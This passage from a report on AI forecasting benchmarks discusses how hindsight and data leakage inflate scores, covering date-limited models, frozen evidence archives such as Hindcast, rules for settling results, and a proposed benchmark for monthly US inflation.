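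Date-limited models also let researchers measure how much hindsight inflates a model's results. Yan and colleagues had models rate 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good or bad for a company's shares, then simulated trading on the ratings. They measured the results with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its volatility. DatedGPT's ratio was 3.20 when the previous year's model rated each year's headlines, and 3.65 when the 2024 model rated them all. For the larger PIT model, the ratio rose from 3.37 to 3.52.

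Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium", in which a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference between the two models' ratings went with a next-day return about 0.26 percentage points higher. This doesn't isolate the effect of hindsight. If two people with no knowledge of the future rated the same headlines and made different mistakes, adding the second person's ratings would also improve the prediction.

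In other tests, hindsight mattered less. He and colleagues found that ChronoBERT's Sharpe ratio was comparable to those of leading models and concluded that the bias was modest in their application. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that PIT portfolios performed about as well as those based on versions trained on later text. The benefit of hindsight seems to depend on the model and the task, so a tester can't correct a score by subtracting a standard amount. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that date limits reduce performance and recommends the ChronoGPT models as a conservative baseline.

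For numerical data, a much smaller model may be enough. Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST, an economic forecasting model with one million parameters. They first trained it for about a day on some ten million artificial series, such as trends, cycles and sudden jumps. For each forecast month, they then fitted standard economic models to the data vintage available at that time, used them to simulate more data, and trained MACROCAST further on that data. This takes under 45 minutes per vintage, including nine minutes of training.

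Carriero and colleagues tested it on 123 US monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024, leaving out forecasts for the first half of 2020. They scored all forecasts against the values published about six months later. The table shows the typical error relative to a simple forecast based on each series' previous value, so lower is better. Chronos-2, from Amazon, is a general forecasting model with 120 million parameters.

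| | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| All series, current month | 0.959 | 0.952 |
| All series, one month ahead | 0.971 | 0.977 |
| All series, twelve months ahead | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 18 headline series, six months ahead | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| Payrolls, one month ahead | 0.747 | 0.849 |

MACROCAST matched a model that may have trained on some of the outcomes, so excluding hindsight seems to have reduced accuracy only a little here. But both models improved on the simple forecast by only a few percent for most series. MACROCAST also can't read news or answer general questions.

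Carriero and colleagues describe the model as free of leakage, with two small exceptions that they disclose. They transformed each series according to a standard list that other researchers had drawn up from revised data, and they used the same later information to exclude some series. Researchers in 2026 also know which kinds of model worked over the past 25 years, and no archive can prevent that knowledge from influencing their choices.

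A cheaper option is to ask an ordinary model only about events after its training ended. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark of 345 questions, excludes from each model's results any question that opened before that model's training cutoff. FutureSearch uses the same approach and estimates that it allows backtests over the past few months. Going back a year or more would require older and weaker models.

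### Freezing the evidence

A model whose training data ends before the outcome can still find the answer in an updated web page. Testers can prevent this by saving the evidence while the question is open, as ForecastGym does with search results. FutureSearch's benchmark Bench to the Future saves the pages themselves, with agents gathering 10,000 to 20,000 per question before the outcome is known. Systems tested later search this collection instead of the internet.

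The second edition, which FutureSearch describes in its release notes, has 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October to December 2025. Each comes with a research summary of about 12,000 characters, so a tester can give every model the same evidence. This allows the tester to measure forecasting skill separately from research skill, which live tests mix together. FutureSearch found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro when the models did their own research, but Gemini did better when both received the same summary.

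The saved pages may still leak information about the future, although FutureSearch says they guarantee "no leakage of the future". Tao and colleagues point out that the original benchmark used live Google search to rank the stored pages, so the order could reflect what became important later. Newer models may also have learned the outcomes in training, especially since FutureSearch has published the questions with their answers. About 27% of the answers are "yes", so a model with no other information could get a Brier score of about 0.20 by answering 27% every time.

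*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Whenever a model searches the archive, the database checks each item's exact creation time and returns only items created before the forecast date. The researchers tested nine open models on 216 settled Polymarket questions, with and without the archive.

Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B improved the most, from 0.234 to 0.179. Access helped on sports and awards questions but hurt on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Fans' excitement led the models to overestimate the song's chances.

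The way Ye and colleagues chose the questions probably made the test too easy. They used Qwen3-32B to check whether the archive supported the outcome that had occurred, and kept only questions with strong support. Suppose Reddit users point clearly to one answer on 100 questions and are right on 70. This filter keeps those 70 and drops the 30 they got wrong, so a model that always follows Reddit's answer gets every remaining question right. The filter may also have favoured Qwen3-32B, since it was used to judge which evidence was convincing.

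Ye and colleagues also balanced the "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83% of the original questions settled as "no". This stops a model from scoring well by always answering "no", but the scores then don't measure how the model would do on ordinary Polymarket questions.

Two smaller leaks are possible. The archive excludes posts with few votes or comments, and some votes and comments may have arrived after the forecast date, so posts that later proved right could have been more likely to be kept. The database check also doesn't prevent a model from remembering outcomes from its training data. All nine models were released before the test period, but newer models will need newer questions, and an archive that ends in January 2026 will contain less and less information relevant to those questions.

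Another drawback of frozen collections, according to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), is that their coverage no longer matches the live web. An agent may do badly because a page it looked for was never saved. Frozen evidence is therefore best for comparing models under equal conditions and less reliable for predicting how well a model will do online.

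### Rules for settlement and access

The remaining exploits concern the ground-truth record, and organisers can prevent many of them with clear rules. The simplest rule is to name in advance the data release that will be used for scoring, which stops entrants from arguing afterwards for the one that suits them.

An organiser can also score every forecast twice, against the first release and against a mature value. If the same system leads on both, revisions don't explain its lead. If the leader changes, the ranking depends on the release. The disadvantages are a long wait for the second score and perhaps two different winners.

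Using several independent sources makes tampering harder. If a temperature question is settled by the median reading from three weather stations, someone has to falsify at least two of the readings. If each station has a 5% chance of giving a false reading, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. Three websites that copy the same station offer no such protection. Many official statistics have only one publisher. For these, the organiser can save a dated copy of the final version, as suggested for the war map.

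Organisers can also drop disputed questions, as Tao and colleagues do. This avoids scoring models on a doubtful record, but only if someone notices the problem in time. It may also remove hard questions more often than easy ones.

Publishers can reduce early access by releasing a figure to everyone at the same moment. A contest organiser can't make a statistics agency do this, but can close entries before anyone has compiled the figure. If a contest on US consumer prices had closed a day before the release on May 15, 2024, the files that appeared online 32 minutes early would have been useless to entrants. Agency staff would still have known the result by then, so a safer deadline would be before the agency collects the data. But the contest would then no longer test nowcasting, since entrants couldn't use evidence from the month itself.

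### Which remedy stops which exploit

| Exploit | Remedy | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the result early | Close entries before anyone can compile it | Unequal private data | No test of nowcasting |
| Corrected data in a backtest | Archived vintages | The model's memory | Many records have no archive |
| Weather data that include later observations | Live forecasts, or starting data available at the time | Scoring against a record the model was trained on | Possible mismatch with the model's training data |
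| Updated pages and search rankings | Pages and rankings saved in advance | The model's memory | Storage and missing pages |
| Outcomes in the model's memory | Future questions or date-limited models | Faulty dates in training text | Long waits or weaker models |
| Published fixes for software bugs | Remove project histories and block internet access | Fixes learned in training | Blocks legitimate documentation too |
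| Choosing a favourable release | Name it in advance, or score two | Errors in the named release | A second wait |
| Tampering with the record | Several sources, averages over time, dated final copies | Changing the event itself | Fewer usable questions |
| Rewards based on early figures | Wait for mature values | Errors that nobody corrects | Slower training |
| Questions that settle early | Score only after the deadline | Bias in which questions people write | Slower rankings |

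### A benchmark for monthly inflation

The following design combines these remedies to test how well AI systems forecast US inflation. Each month, entrants forecast the one-month change in the seasonally adjusted consumer price index. The organiser calculates the change from two index levels in the same release, so a change of base year can't create a false jump. The schedule for March 2027 would be as follows.

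| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 25, noon | The organiser publishes the question and a package of as-of data and saved news |
| February 26, noon | Entries close, and the organiser publishes their hashes |
| March | The bureau collects prices |
| Mid-April | The bureau publishes the first release, and the organiser calculates the first score |
| 365 days after the first release | The organiser calculates the second score |

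Entries close before the month begins, so not even the bureau's staff can know the result. The 24-hour window gives everyone nearly the same information. The 365-day wait leaves time for the bureau's yearly update of its seasonal adjustment, which it publishes each February. A 180-day wait would miss that update for some months.

The benchmark has two divisions. In one, systems receive only the organiser's package and have no internet access, so the scores compare the models. In the other, entrants can search the web and use private data if they disclose their sources. Each operator names one main entry in advance, and the results of all its other versions stay on the leaderboard.

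Entrants give a median and an 80% range, which the organiser grades with the weighted interval score (WIS). Suppose the first release is 0.4% and the value a year later is 0.2%, an unusually large revision.

| | Median | 80% range | WIS on first release | WIS after 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant A | 0.3% | 0.1% to 0.5% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Entrant B | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% | 0.013 | 0.147 |

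B wins on the first release and A on the later value. The organiser publishes both scores and never replaces one with the other. If the bureau publishes no figure, for example because a funding lapse has stopped its work, the organiser cancels that month's question for everyone.

With only one question a month, a test can take years to show which of two systems is better. Suppose the better system's average score is 10% lower than its rival's, and the monthly gap between them has a standard deviation of 40% of the rival's average. The organiser would need (2 × 40 / 10)² = 64 months for the lead to reach two standard errors. Adding questions on eight components, such as food, energy and rent, would shorten the wait, though the benefit is limited because their prices often move together. If they provide as much evidence as three independent questions, the wait falls to about 21 months.

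Meanwhile, the organiser can run a backtest on ALFRED vintages. It can test date-limited models on every month after their cutoff, but ordinary language models only on months after their training ended. The organiser runs each system twice, once on original inputs and once on revised inputs, and lists the results separately from the live scores.
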